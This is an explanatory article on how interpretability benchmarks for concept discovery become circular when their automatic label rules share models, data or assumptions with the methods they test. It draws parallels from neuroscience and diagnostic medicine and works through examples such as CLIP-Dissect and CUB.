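# Circularity in automatically labelled concept benchmarks

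## What concept benchmarks measure and how they become circular

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained neural networks. Those who work on concept discovery look for the human-understandable concepts that a network has learned. A concept here is a property that a person can name and that an input either has or lacks, such as "striped" for a photograph or "legal text" for a paragraph. To compare discovery methods, researchers build benchmarks that score each method by how well it agrees with a fixed set of labels that count as correct. Hand-made labels are expensive, and for some questions nobody knows how to make them. Benchmark builders therefore often use a label rule, an automatic procedure that produces the "correct" labels. A benchmark becomes circular when the label rule and a tested method rely on the same model, data or assumption. The two may then agree because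 both make the same mistakes, and the agreement still counts as success.

### Activations, units and layers

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. In a classifier, the final layer has one output neuron for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest output. The layer just before it is the penultimate layer. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write the score for class k as w_k · h + b_k, where h is the vector of penultimate activations, w_k is the class's list of weights and b_k is a constant. Because each score is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, the end of a classifier is a convenient place to look for concepts.

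A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input. A single neuron is a unit, and so is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted sum of many neurons. Many neurons don't track a single concept. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes this problem, called polysemanticity, in which one neuron often activates on a mix of seemingly unrelated inputs. The paper attributes it to superposition, in which a network stores a vast number of concepts by spreading each over a combination of neurons.

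### How researchers look for concepts

The most direct approach is to pick a neuron and look for words that describe it. Feldhus and Kopf trace the version for language models to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, from the text that most activated it. Using language models to describe units, and usually to score the descriptions too, is called automated interpretation. For image models, researchers often use CLIP, which places images and text in one space and so can score any image against any word. They can then compare a neuron's activations over many images with CLIP's scores for thousands of words and keep the word that matches best.

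Other methods collect activations from many inputs instead of starting from existing neurons. They then cluster the activations, or factorise the whole table of them into a smaller number of recurring patterns. Each cluster or pattern is a candidate concept, but a person or a model still has to name it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) refines the same idea. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. In the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the SAE turns an activation vector x into a vector z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), which is usually much longer than x and mostly zeros, and then rebuilds x as W_dec z + b_dec. Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts the weights W and constants b. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of activity in z, which produces a large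 dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any one input. Each entry of z is a unit, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this feature adds to the activations.

SAEs suit a network whose activations are sums of this kind. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions in activation space that add together. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n, where h is the network's hidden state and each c_i is the vector for one concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange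 the days of the week. The weak form is much harder to refute but implies less, since evidence about one feature in one model doesn't carry over to other features or models.

Supervised methods begin with the concept instead. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction perpendicular to the dividing plane is the concept activation vector. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) builds named concepts into the network. It first predicts concepts such as "black wings" from the image, then predicts the class from those concept scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) explains that CBMs are attractive because a person can inspect the scores and correct a wrong one, which should improve the prediction. The original CBMs need concept labels for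 their training data. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways newer CBMs avoid this need. Some use CLIP or a language model to supply and detect the concepts. Others use an SAE or a similar method to find patterns first, then name them.

### Scoring a unit against a concept

Evaluations of these methods look very different on the surface, but most of them share one form. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fit 19 earlier studies into a framework they call NeuronEval. It has three ingredients:

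- an activation vector a, which holds the unit's activation on each input in a set of test inputs, the probing dataset
- a concept vector c, which holds, for each of the same inputs, whether the concept is present (or how probable that is)
- a score s(a, c), which compares the two

Many scores need yes-or-no values. The evaluator then sets the highest activations, say the top 5%, to 1 and all others to 0.

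Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. A "pets" neuron activates on the first three, so its activation vector is a = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. The concept vector for "dog" is [1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0], and the one for "animal" is all ones. Three common metrics compare such vectors. Recall is the share of the activating inputs that have the concept. Precision is the share of the inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that both have the concept and activate the neuron by the number that do either or both.

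| Proposed concept | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as the overly broad "animal", and precision gives it the same score as the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". Only IoU identifies "pet" as the right answer. Oikarinen and colleagues generalise this into two sanity checks, the extra-labels and missing-labels tests. These definitions treat the neuron's activations as the truth and the concept as the prediction. Some studies do the reverse, which swaps recall and precision, so it is easy to confuse the two when comparing papers.

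NeuronEval separates four choices an evaluator has to make: the metric, the source of the concept vector, the granularity (whole images and texts, or single pixels and tokens), and the probing dataset. The concept vector may come from a labelled dataset, human raters, a model's guesses, or the prompts a generative model used to make the test inputs.

Oikarinen and colleagues devote their tests to the metric, but circularity depends mostly on where the concept vector comes from, and no choice of metric can fix it. The score depends only on a and c, so even the best metric only measures how well a unit matches the labels. If the vector for "pet" mistakenly has a 1 for the bear, a unit that fires on the bear scores higher.

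### Why the labels are so often automatic

The obvious remedy is to have people label everything, but that takes many judgements. CUB, a collection of bird photographs that serves as the standard benchmark for CBMs, needs nearly 3.7 million to cover its 11,788 images and 312 attributes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each image had a single annotator, and that some annotators marked body and tail features as present in photographs that show only the head. Medical images need experts, who cost more. People must also choose which concepts to label, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incomplete concept lists are the normal case, partly because it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need.

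The cost of labelling has also shaped the choice of metric. Recall needs labels only for the inputs that strongly activate a unit, and Oikarinen and colleagues give this as a main reason why existing crowdsourced studies measure little else. Most other metrics need the full concept vector, which has a label for every input. Oikarinen and colleagues expect that raters labelling every input would produce noisy labels, because most inputs lack any given concept.

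More money for human labels would solve only part of the problem. A perfect set of labels for "striped" establishes which images have stripes, but not whether the network represents stripes, in which unit, or whether it uses some other property that has no everyday name. Chanin notes that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so researchers studying SAEs fall back on proxies. For neurons, Feldhus and Kopf add that it is often ambiguous what a polysemantic unit "does", so human annotators have no clear answer to write down.

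Label rules fill these gaps. A benchmark builder might assume that each output neuron of a classifier stands for its class, have CLIP or a language model decide which inputs show a concept, or copy one set of labels to every image in a class. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves. All of these approaches replace missing knowledge with an assumption. That is often reasonable, and a label rule can be fairly accurate, but the benchmark risks becoming circular when it tests a method that makes the same assumption.

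### Circularity

A benchmark is circular when its label rule and the method it tests share something that makes them agree whether or not they are right. A shared error is an item on which both are wrong.

In the six-animal example, suppose a benchmark builder uses CLIP to decide which images show a pet. CLIP labels the dogs and the cat correctly but also labels the bear a pet, perhaps because the photograph shows it in someone's garden, so the benchmark's concept vector is [1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0]. Two methods then search the same network for its "pet" unit. Method A relies on CLIP and picks a unit that fires on the first four images. Method B works from hand-picked examples and finds the real pets neuron, which fires on the first three. Against correct labels, B gets an IoU of 1 and A gets 3/4. Against the CLIP labels, these scores are reversed and the worse method ranks first, because A and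 the benchmark share a single error, the bear.

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which concerns the automatic grading of written reports, warns that overlap between the writer and the grader may be accidental, for example when both use the same underlying language model or a similar prompt.

The idea of circular evaluation is older than concept benchmarks. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, studied datasets in areas such as medicine where the inputs include the measurements that define the target, so a model can look excellent by reconstructing the definition. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, give an example from search engines using BM25, a classic formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. If the top ten documents by BM25 count as the relevant ones, BM25 gets a perfect score on its top ten, which no one would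 take seriously. The circularity is harder to spot when a language model both ranks and grades the results. Dietz and colleagues took real search systems, reordered their results with an automatic grader called Umbrela, and then scored them with Umbrela. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, while human judgements put them between 0.68 and 0.72. The reordering also improved results by human judgement, so in this case circularity exaggerated a real gain.

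CUB also has a circular label rule. The version that CBM researchers normally use gives every image of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote within that species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model that recognises the species can therefore reach 100% concept accuracy by looking up the species' list, without detecting any concept in the image. They also found that the species-level labels match the original annotations of individual images on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so a model that reported only what each annotator saw would score about 82%. Because the label rule and the lookup model both rely on the species, they make the same error when a concept typical of the species is hidden in the photograph.

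### Noise, overfitting and leakage

Random label errors lower an accurate method's score, whereas systematic errors can raise the score of a method that repeats them. Suppose 10% of the labels for a yes-or-no concept are wrong at random. A method with true accuracy p then has an expected measured accuracy of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). A perfect method scores 0.90, and one with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.74. The gap shrinks, but the better method stays ahead. But a method that repeats exactly the errors in the labels has a true accuracy of 0.90 and a measured accuracy of 1.00, so it beats the perfect method. Using more annotators per image reduces random noise but doesn't correct a rule that is consistently wrong. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the CUB judgements that annotators were most certain about, agreement with the species-level labels rose from about 82% to just 84%. They conclude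 that the mismatch is mainly structural.

Overfitting to a test set is a separate problem from circularity. It happens when developers train or tune a method on the test items, or on something close to them, so that the method does well there and worse elsewhere. Fresh test items reveal overfitting, but they do not reveal circularity if the same rule labels them, because the new labels will still contain the errors that the rule shares with the method. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for producing explanations and for evaluating them. This protects well against overfitting, but it does not remove circularity when both steps use the same CLIP model. Dietz and colleagues likewise list circularity separately from test-set leaks and from systems "trained for the test".

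Circularity is most easily confused with concept leakage, a well-known problem of CBMs. A CBM leaks when a concept score carries more information about the class than the concept itself would give. For example, a model might score "curved beak" at 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another. Both values mean yes, but the second stage of the model can use the difference to identify the species. Concept accuracy tends to miss this. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with essentially the same concept accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5, but one had a lot of additional structure in its scores.

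Parisini and colleagues define leakage through mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Alshami and colleagues use their measure in this form for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; class) − I(true concept; class)] / H(class))

H(class) is the total uncertainty about the class. A positive value means the model's score contains more information about the class than the correct label would.

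Leakage is a property of a model's concept scores, and it can occur even when every label is correct. Circularity depends on both the method and the labels used to score it, so changing the labels can remove it without changing the model. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, because when the concept list is incomplete, a model may need the extra information to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. Circularity seems to have no similar defence, since it distorts the score and adds nothing to the model.

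A leakage measure also can't replace a check on circularity. If a model recognises a bird's species and looks up its concepts, its predictions are identical to the "true" concepts in CUB's species-level labels. The two mutual-information terms in the formula are then equal, so the leakage is exactly zero. But the model's answer for "curved beak" may still have nothing to do with the beak in the photograph.

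## What a label rule and a method can share, and how much that inflates the score

To judge whether a benchmark is circular, we can trace one of its labels, say "striped: yes" for one photograph, back through everything that produced it until we reach a person's judgement, a choice the benchmark builder made, or the output of a trained model. We then trace the tested method's answer in the same way. Anything that appears in both traces can make the label and the answer wrong together. In the six-animal example, CLIP appeared in both, and the label and the answer were both wrong about the bear.

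The overlap can lie in any of these:

- the model: one network, such as CLIP, both labels the test images and names the units
- the layer: the rule and the method read the same activations, so both miss whatever that layer blurs or discards
- the data: both learn a concept from the same inputs, and if every striped animal in them stands on grass, both may mistake grass for stripes
- the candidate word list: both pick from one vocabulary, and if it lacks "striped", both may settle for "zebra"
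- the objective: the method maximises the quantity that the benchmark reports, which it can do because, as *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out, computing a metric for explanations requires no hidden label
- the assumption about geometry: both look for concepts of one shape, such as a straight direction in activation space, and overlook any concept with a different shape

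The overlap is sometimes indirect. Two labelling models with different names may derive from the same base model or have been trained on the same captions. A method may avoid the rule's model but still use a word list that model generated.

An overlap makes shared errors possible, but it doesn't prove there are any. Two procedures can use the same photographs without harm if the labels on them are right. How much an overlap inflates the score depends on how often the rule is wrong and how many of its errors the method repeats.

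### The arithmetic for yes-or-no labels

Take one yes-or-no concept and a large set of inputs. Let m be the share of inputs on which the method is wrong, r the share on which the label rule is wrong, and q the share on which both are wrong. The method is then wrong alone on m − q of the inputs, and the rule is wrong alone on r − q. On those inputs they disagree, since one gives the true answer and the other its opposite. On all other inputs they agree. Either both are right, or both are wrong, and with only two possible answers two wrong ones must match. So

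measured agreement = 1 − (m − q) − (r − q) = 1 − m − r + 2q

Suppose the rule is wrong on 20% of inputs (r = 0.20), method A is also wrong on 20%, and method B is wrong on 10%. If a method's errors are independent of the rule's, they coincide only by chance, so q = m × r, which is 0.02 for B. The table keeps B's errors independent of the rule's and varies how many of the rule's errors A repeats.

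| Method | True accuracy | q | Share of the rule's errors repeated | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, independent errors | 0.90 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.74 |
| A, independent errors | 0.80 | 0.04 | 20% | 0.68 |
| A, level with B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 35% | 0.74 |
| A, score equals true accuracy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| A, same errors as the rule | 0.80 | 0.20 | 100% | 1.00 |

A scores higher than the better method once q exceeds 0.07, meaning A repeats more than 35% of the rule's errors. A would repeat 20% by chance, so the ranking can reverse even if A doesn't repeat most of the rule's errors.

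The formula is equivalent to (1 − m) − (r − q) + q, where 1 − m is the method's true accuracy. The score loses r − q, the share of inputs on which the method was right but the rule marked it wrong, and gains q, the share on which the method was wrong but the rule marked it right. Independent noise lowers scores because a method that is right most of the time will also be right on most of the inputs the rule mislabels, so it loses more points than it gains. Each rule error that the method repeats turns a loss into a gain, and once the method repeats more than half of the rule's errors, its score is higher than its true accuracy.

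Between 35% and 50%, A's score is still below its true accuracy, but A already ranks above B. A benchmark can therefore rank methods in the wrong order while understating the accuracy of every one, so low scores for all methods don't show that the benchmark is free of circularity.

The formula also shows that two methods are easiest to rank wrongly when their error rates are close, as in a tight contest at the top of a leaderboard. The worse method scores higher than the better one when its q is larger by more than half the difference between their error rates. In the example the error rates differ by 0.10, so A needs an extra 0.05. If they differed by only 0.01, an extra 0.005 would be enough, which is 2.5% of this rule's errors.

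Since q can't be larger than r, shared errors can raise a score above the true accuracy by at most r, and can distort the gap between two methods by at most 2r. If the rule is wrong on 2% of inputs, no method scores more than two points above its true accuracy, and when two methods' scores differ by more than four points, the higher-scoring method is more accurate. A builder can estimate r by checking a sample of labels by hand. Estimating q also requires checking the method's answers on that sample. When language or vision-language models are involved, published measurements of how often such models err together suggest plausible values for q.

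In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated the same effect for a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.80 and labels that were wrong 10% of the time. Measured accuracy was 0.74 when the errors were independent and 0.90 when the classifier repeated all of the labels' errors, as the formula predicts.

### Rare concepts and many classes

Accuracy can be high even when a classifier identifies a rare concept poorly, and most concepts are rare. In one of Foody's simulations, 100 of 1,000 cases are truly positive. The classifier marks 260 cases as positive, 80 of them (31%) correctly. The labels have a 10% error rate and mark 180 cases as positive, half of them wrongly. If the errors are independent, 90 of the classifier's 260 positives match the labels. If the classifier repeats the labels' errors, 170 match, or 65%. The true IoU is 0.29, while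 the measured IoU is 0.26 with independent errors and 0.63 with shared ones. Shared errors therefore raise measured accuracy ten points above its true value, but more than double the IoU.

A more sophisticated metric does not prevent this inflation. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for guessing, is reputed to be hard to inflate. Yet it reached 0.65 when Foody tested a classifier that was right only half the time against labels with a 30% error rate, where the classifier shared all of the label errors.

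With more than two classes, the rule and the method can both be wrong and still disagree. For example, the rule may label a photograph of a wolf as a husky while the method labels it as a fox. Let s be the share of inputs on which both give the *same* wrong answer. Agreement is then 1 − m − r + q + s, which reduces to the earlier formula when there are only two classes, because s then equals q. If errors are independent and spread evenly over 100 classes, s is close to zero, and in the example B's score falls from 0.74 to 0.72 and A's from 0.68 to 0.64. A method that always repeats the rule's mistakes still scores 1.00. If A gives the rule's wrong answer whenever both are wrong, it now overtakes B when q is just over 0.06, or about 30% of the rule's errors instead of 35%.

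So with more classes, independent errors lower the score slightly more, while copied errors raise it as much as before. Identical wrong answers also become stronger evidence of a shared source, because chance produces so few of them, but they don't prove it. Two labellers with nothing in common may well both mistake a husky for a wolf because the animals look alike. The formula doesn't distinguish errors that coincide because an input is hard from errors that coincide because one model produced both answers. Replacing the shared model helps only with the second kind.

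### Double dipping in neuroscience

Other sciences had this problem long before concept benchmarks existed. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it.

Their main example comes from brain imaging, where a scanner records activity in around 100,000 small volumes of tissue, called voxels. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in one brain region revealed the object's category and the task. They used all the data to pick the voxels in that region whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the data, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and testing it on the even-numbered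 ones. The classifier identified both category and task with over 90% accuracy.

They then fed random numbers through the same analysis and got equivalent results. The selection step had used both the training and the test data, so it kept voxels whose noise happened to match across the two, even though the split itself looked clean. With an independent selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for task also fell to chance, while accuracy for category dropped to about 75% and remained significant. Both had scored above 90% in the circular analysis, so those scores could not distinguish the real but somewhat exaggerated category result from the spurious task result.

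The problem remains even when the effect is real and the selection is careful. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region equally active in conditions A and B but inactive in D, located it with a rigorous test of A against D, and then compared A with B using the same data. The comparison of A with B gave a false positive in 20 of 100 runs, when about five would be expected at the significance level used.

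Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that these papers' main claims are false, since a claim may not rest on the distorted result and many distortions may be small. They suggest that the practice persisted because it makes results look better, and call circularity "the error that beautifies results". Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimated that a related form, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery, had affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade.

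Double dipping closely resembles circularity in concept benchmarks, but selecting on separate data fixes it, because the selection and the test share only noise, which changes from one dataset to the next. A label rule's systematic errors recur in new data, so separate data doesn't help against them.

### Contaminated criteria and incorporated tests

Psychologists call this fault criterion contamination. A criterion is the standard by which they judge a test, such as later job performance. McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* defines a contaminated criterion as one based wholly or partly on the test it should be judging. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score in critical reasoning and then rates that employee's decision making.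 The score may influence the rating as much as the decisions do, and if so, the test will seem to predict performance very well. Keeping the score from the supervisor would solve this particular problem.

Medicine has the most developed account of this problem, because doctors often have to judge a new test against an imperfect reference standard, the procedure that decides who counts as having the disease. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, use "incorporation bias" for cases where the test's own result feeds into the reference standard. One study assessed how well a blood protein called troponin T predicts major cardiac events, but those events included heart attacks, which were defined by raised troponin. In another, two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure by reviewing their charts, including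 chest X-rays. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, a result that mostly reflects the cardiologists' use of X-rays in the diagnosis.

The average size of the effect is less clear. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) compared 487 studies of medical tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result in people with the disease by the odds in people without it. The ratio was 1.4 times as high in studies with incorporation as in the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8. Only 24 of the studies had the flaw, so the data are compatible with both no inflation and nearly threefold inflation.

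Incorporation can also bias a comparison between methods. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* (2015) reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker of infection in newborns. In ten of them, the marker it was compared with was also part of the reference standard, which favours the established test over the new one. A concept benchmark whose labels come from a popular method would favour that method in the same way.

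A test and its reference standard can also make the same errors when neither influences the other. Kohn and colleagues give the example of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. Bacterial culture found eight of the 27 and a genetic test found ten, so the genetic test's true sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) was 10/27, or 37%. But the genetic test was positive for five of the eight culture-positive patients, so a study that used culture as the reference would report a sensitivity of 5/8, or 62.5%. The estimate is too high because the two methods tend to miss the same patients. The numbers are small, but the mechanism is general. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) gives a constructed example in which a correlation of 0.4 between test and reference among the sick raises apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96%.

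Dental AI is the closest match to concept benchmarks. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of systems that detect inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the "correct" answer was a person's reading of the same image the system received, and in one more, the source of the labels could not be determined. A single digital X-ray reveals only about 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirm. When a lesion doesn't show on the X-ray, both the reader and the system miss it, and the benchmark counts this as agreement.

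Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that a system with a reported sensitivity of 90% would detect about 26% of actual disease if it simply reproduced its human readers' judgments. They present this as a scenario rather than a correction, because a real system may detect things the readers miss, or miss more than they do, and data labelled by those readers can't show which. One commercial product family scored 92.3% against people reading the same X-rays and 47.9% against an independent three-dimensional scan. The two studies differed in size, design and patients, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the labels.

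Their review also explains why blinding, a standard safeguard in medicine, doesn't carry over. Blinding the reader to the system's output prevents incorporation bias, but it has no effect on errors that both make because the image lacks the information. Only a reference based on information the system did not use can expose those errors. By the same reasoning, finishing a benchmark's labels before any method runs isn't enough. This blinds the labeller to the methods' output, but if the labels and the methods draw on the same activations, they can still share errors.

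A biased study can still be informative when the direction of the bias is known. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of scans for blocked brain shunts in children. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the surgeons had certainly looked at the scans. This bias could only have raised the scans' measured accuracy, yet they still performed poorly, so the unfavourable conclusion holds.

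### Estimating errors without correct labels

A benchmark measures the agreement but not m, r or q, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. Latent-class estimation, used in medical statistics, partly solves this problem by treating the true answer as a hidden variable and inferring error rates from the pattern of agreement between imperfect tests.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests given to the same people in two populations can be enough to estimate both tests' error rates, when the disease is common in one population and rare in the other. There are six unknowns: a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test, and the disease's prevalence in each population. In each population, the results fall into four groups (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement). The shares of the four groups add up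 to one, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and the two together supply six, as many as there are unknowns.

Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. The estimates agree well with these rates, even though the method used no correct labels.

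The assumptions are demanding. The two populations must differ in prevalence, and each test must have the same error rates in both. Every solution also has a mirror image that swaps sick and healthy, so the analyst has to add prior knowledge, for instance that the standard test is better than chance. The most important assumption is that the two tests err independently once the true state is fixed. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it fits their own pair of skin tests less well. Because the model fits six unknowns to six numbers exactly, there are no spare data to check whether the assumptions hold.

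For concept labels, the two tests could be a label rule and a human annotator, and the two populations could be a set of zoo photographs, where stripes are common, and a set of street scenes, where they are rare. If the annotator's errors are unrelated to the rule's, the calculation gives an estimate of r without anyone knowing the true labels. But if the annotator is replaced with method A from the earlier example, which is wrong on the same 20% of inputs as the rule, the two tests agree on every input in both sets. Error rates of zero then fit the data perfectly, and the calculation gives that estimate for both the rule and the method. Because it assumes that their errors are independent, it treats the errors they share as correct labels.

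More conventional corrections do no better. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021) tested several ways of adjusting for a faulty reference. None was designed to handle dependent errors, and all performed poorly in the scenarios that included them.

Adding a third source of labels lets an analyst account for correlated errors between particular pairs of labellers. Three labellers and two populations give fourteen independent numbers for eight unknowns, and the analyst can use some of the six extra numbers to estimate these correlations. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* (2022) does this for four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measure the same biological process, so the model allows their errors to be correlated with each other but treats them as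 independent of the other two tests' errors.

The analyst still has to know which pairs to connect. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) recommends deciding this in advance from knowledge of how the tests work. For concept labels, this means tracing what each labeller is built on. If two of three labellers use CLIP, the model must include a term for that pair, and the third labeller must be built on something other than CLIP.

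## Labels taken from the network's final layer

A benchmark builder can treat the name of a class as the true concept of the classifier's output neuron for that class, or use the final layer's weights to label neurons in the layer below. Both methods rely on the last-layer assumption, which holds that the neurons or weights of the final layer reveal the true concepts. This assumption is fairly safe for the names of output neurons but much less safe for labels derived from the weights.

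### How CLIP-Dissect names a neuron

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, proposed what became the usual test on output neurons, together with a naming method that gave the paper its title. The method needs a trained network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words. It has three steps:

1. CLIP turns each image i into a vector I_i and each word j into a vector T_j. Their inner product, P_ij = I_i · T_j, is high when the word suits the image, as far as CLIP can tell.
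2. The network processes the same images, and the researcher records the neuron's activation on each one.
3. The method compares the neuron's activations with each word's column of P and picks the word that matches best.

The comparison in step 3 can take several forms. Oikarinen and Weng settled on one called SoftWPMI, which looks at the 100 images that activate the neuron most and gives the top ones slightly more weight. Each word then gets the score

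log p(word | top images) − λ log p(word)

The first probability comes from CLIP. The second measures how well the word fits the top images of all the neurons in the layer, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, a word that suits almost any photograph could become the label for many neurons.

### The test on output neurons

Oikarinen and Weng ran their test on ResNet-50, a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The correct label for each output neuron is the name of its class, such as "sea lion". The method is given the neuron's activations but not its class. To give partial credit for near misses such as "seal", they convert the method's label and the class name into vectors and measure their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. They do this once with CLIP's text encoder and once with mpnet, a separate sentence encoder.

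The CLIP-Dissect paper compares its method with two others. Network Dissection matches a neuron's activations against Broden, a dataset in which people labelled individual pixels with concepts. MILAN(b) is a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of neurons.

| Method | Candidate words | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden labels | 0.6929 | 0.2952 |
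| MILAN(b) | none (writes free text) | 0.7080 | 0.2788 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden labels | 0.7393 | 0.4201 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.7456 | 0.4161 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 10,000 common words | 0.7661 | 0.4696 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.7900 | 0.5257 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet class names | 0.9902 | 0.9746 |

With the class names as candidates, CLIP-Dissect also gave 95% of the neurons exactly the right name.

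Most of this success isn't circular. People chose the class names and sorted the photographs, and training then pushed each output neuron to respond to its class. CLIP had no part in that, so its errors on images can only lower CLIP-Dissect's score. Guessing among 1,000 names would be right for one neuron in a thousand, so a result of 95% is good evidence that the method can match a neuron to its class.

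The overlap is in the word list. All the CLIP-Dissect rows in the table use the same network and the same images (ImageNet's validation set), and differ only in the list. When the list consists of the class names, the method only has to match 1,000 names to 1,000 neurons, and never has to choose between "sea lion", "seal", "animal" and "beach". For a hidden neuron, nobody can supply a list that is sure to contain the answer. The result with 20,000 common words is closer to real use, but a list of single words can't contain "sea lion", so 0.5257 reflects gaps in the list as well as mistakes by the method.

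Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Describe-and-Dissect*, reused the test for DnD, a method in which a language model summarises captions of a neuron's top images. They excluded CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because, they argued, a candidate list can include the answer, which gives these methods "an unfair advantage". The objection is reasonable, but it leaves MILAN as the only competitor. DnD beat MILAN easily, scoring 0.7598 by CLIP and 0.4588 by mpnet. CLIP-Dissect had already scored higher on both measures using a candidate list of 20,000 common words that was not based on the ImageNet classes.

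When methods use lists, the simplest remedy is to give them all the same one. Oikarinen and Weng did this with a scene classifier, for the 267 of its 365 classes that appear among Broden's labels. CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection both used Broden's images and words, and Network Dissection also had Broden's human annotations. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44%. The 58% is lower than the earlier 95%, but the shared list makes this result better evidence that one method outperforms the other.

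### Settings, images and encoders

Oikarinen and Weng also chose the method's settings using the same output neurons they tested it on. They compared four versions of step 3, which named 15.9%, 87.0%, 89.8% and 95.0% of the neurons correctly, and kept the best. This resembles the double dipping that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found in brain imaging, although luck can't explain much of the result here. With 1,000 neurons, the standard error of a 95% score is about 0.7 points, far less than the 5.2-point gap between the best two versions.

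A bigger worry is that the settings may suit output neurons in particular. One of the rejected versions worked best on these neurons when it used the top 28 images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so the top 28 images for an output neuron probably come almost entirely from one class. A hidden neuron might respond to five images or five thousand, and the test doesn't show which setting would suit it.

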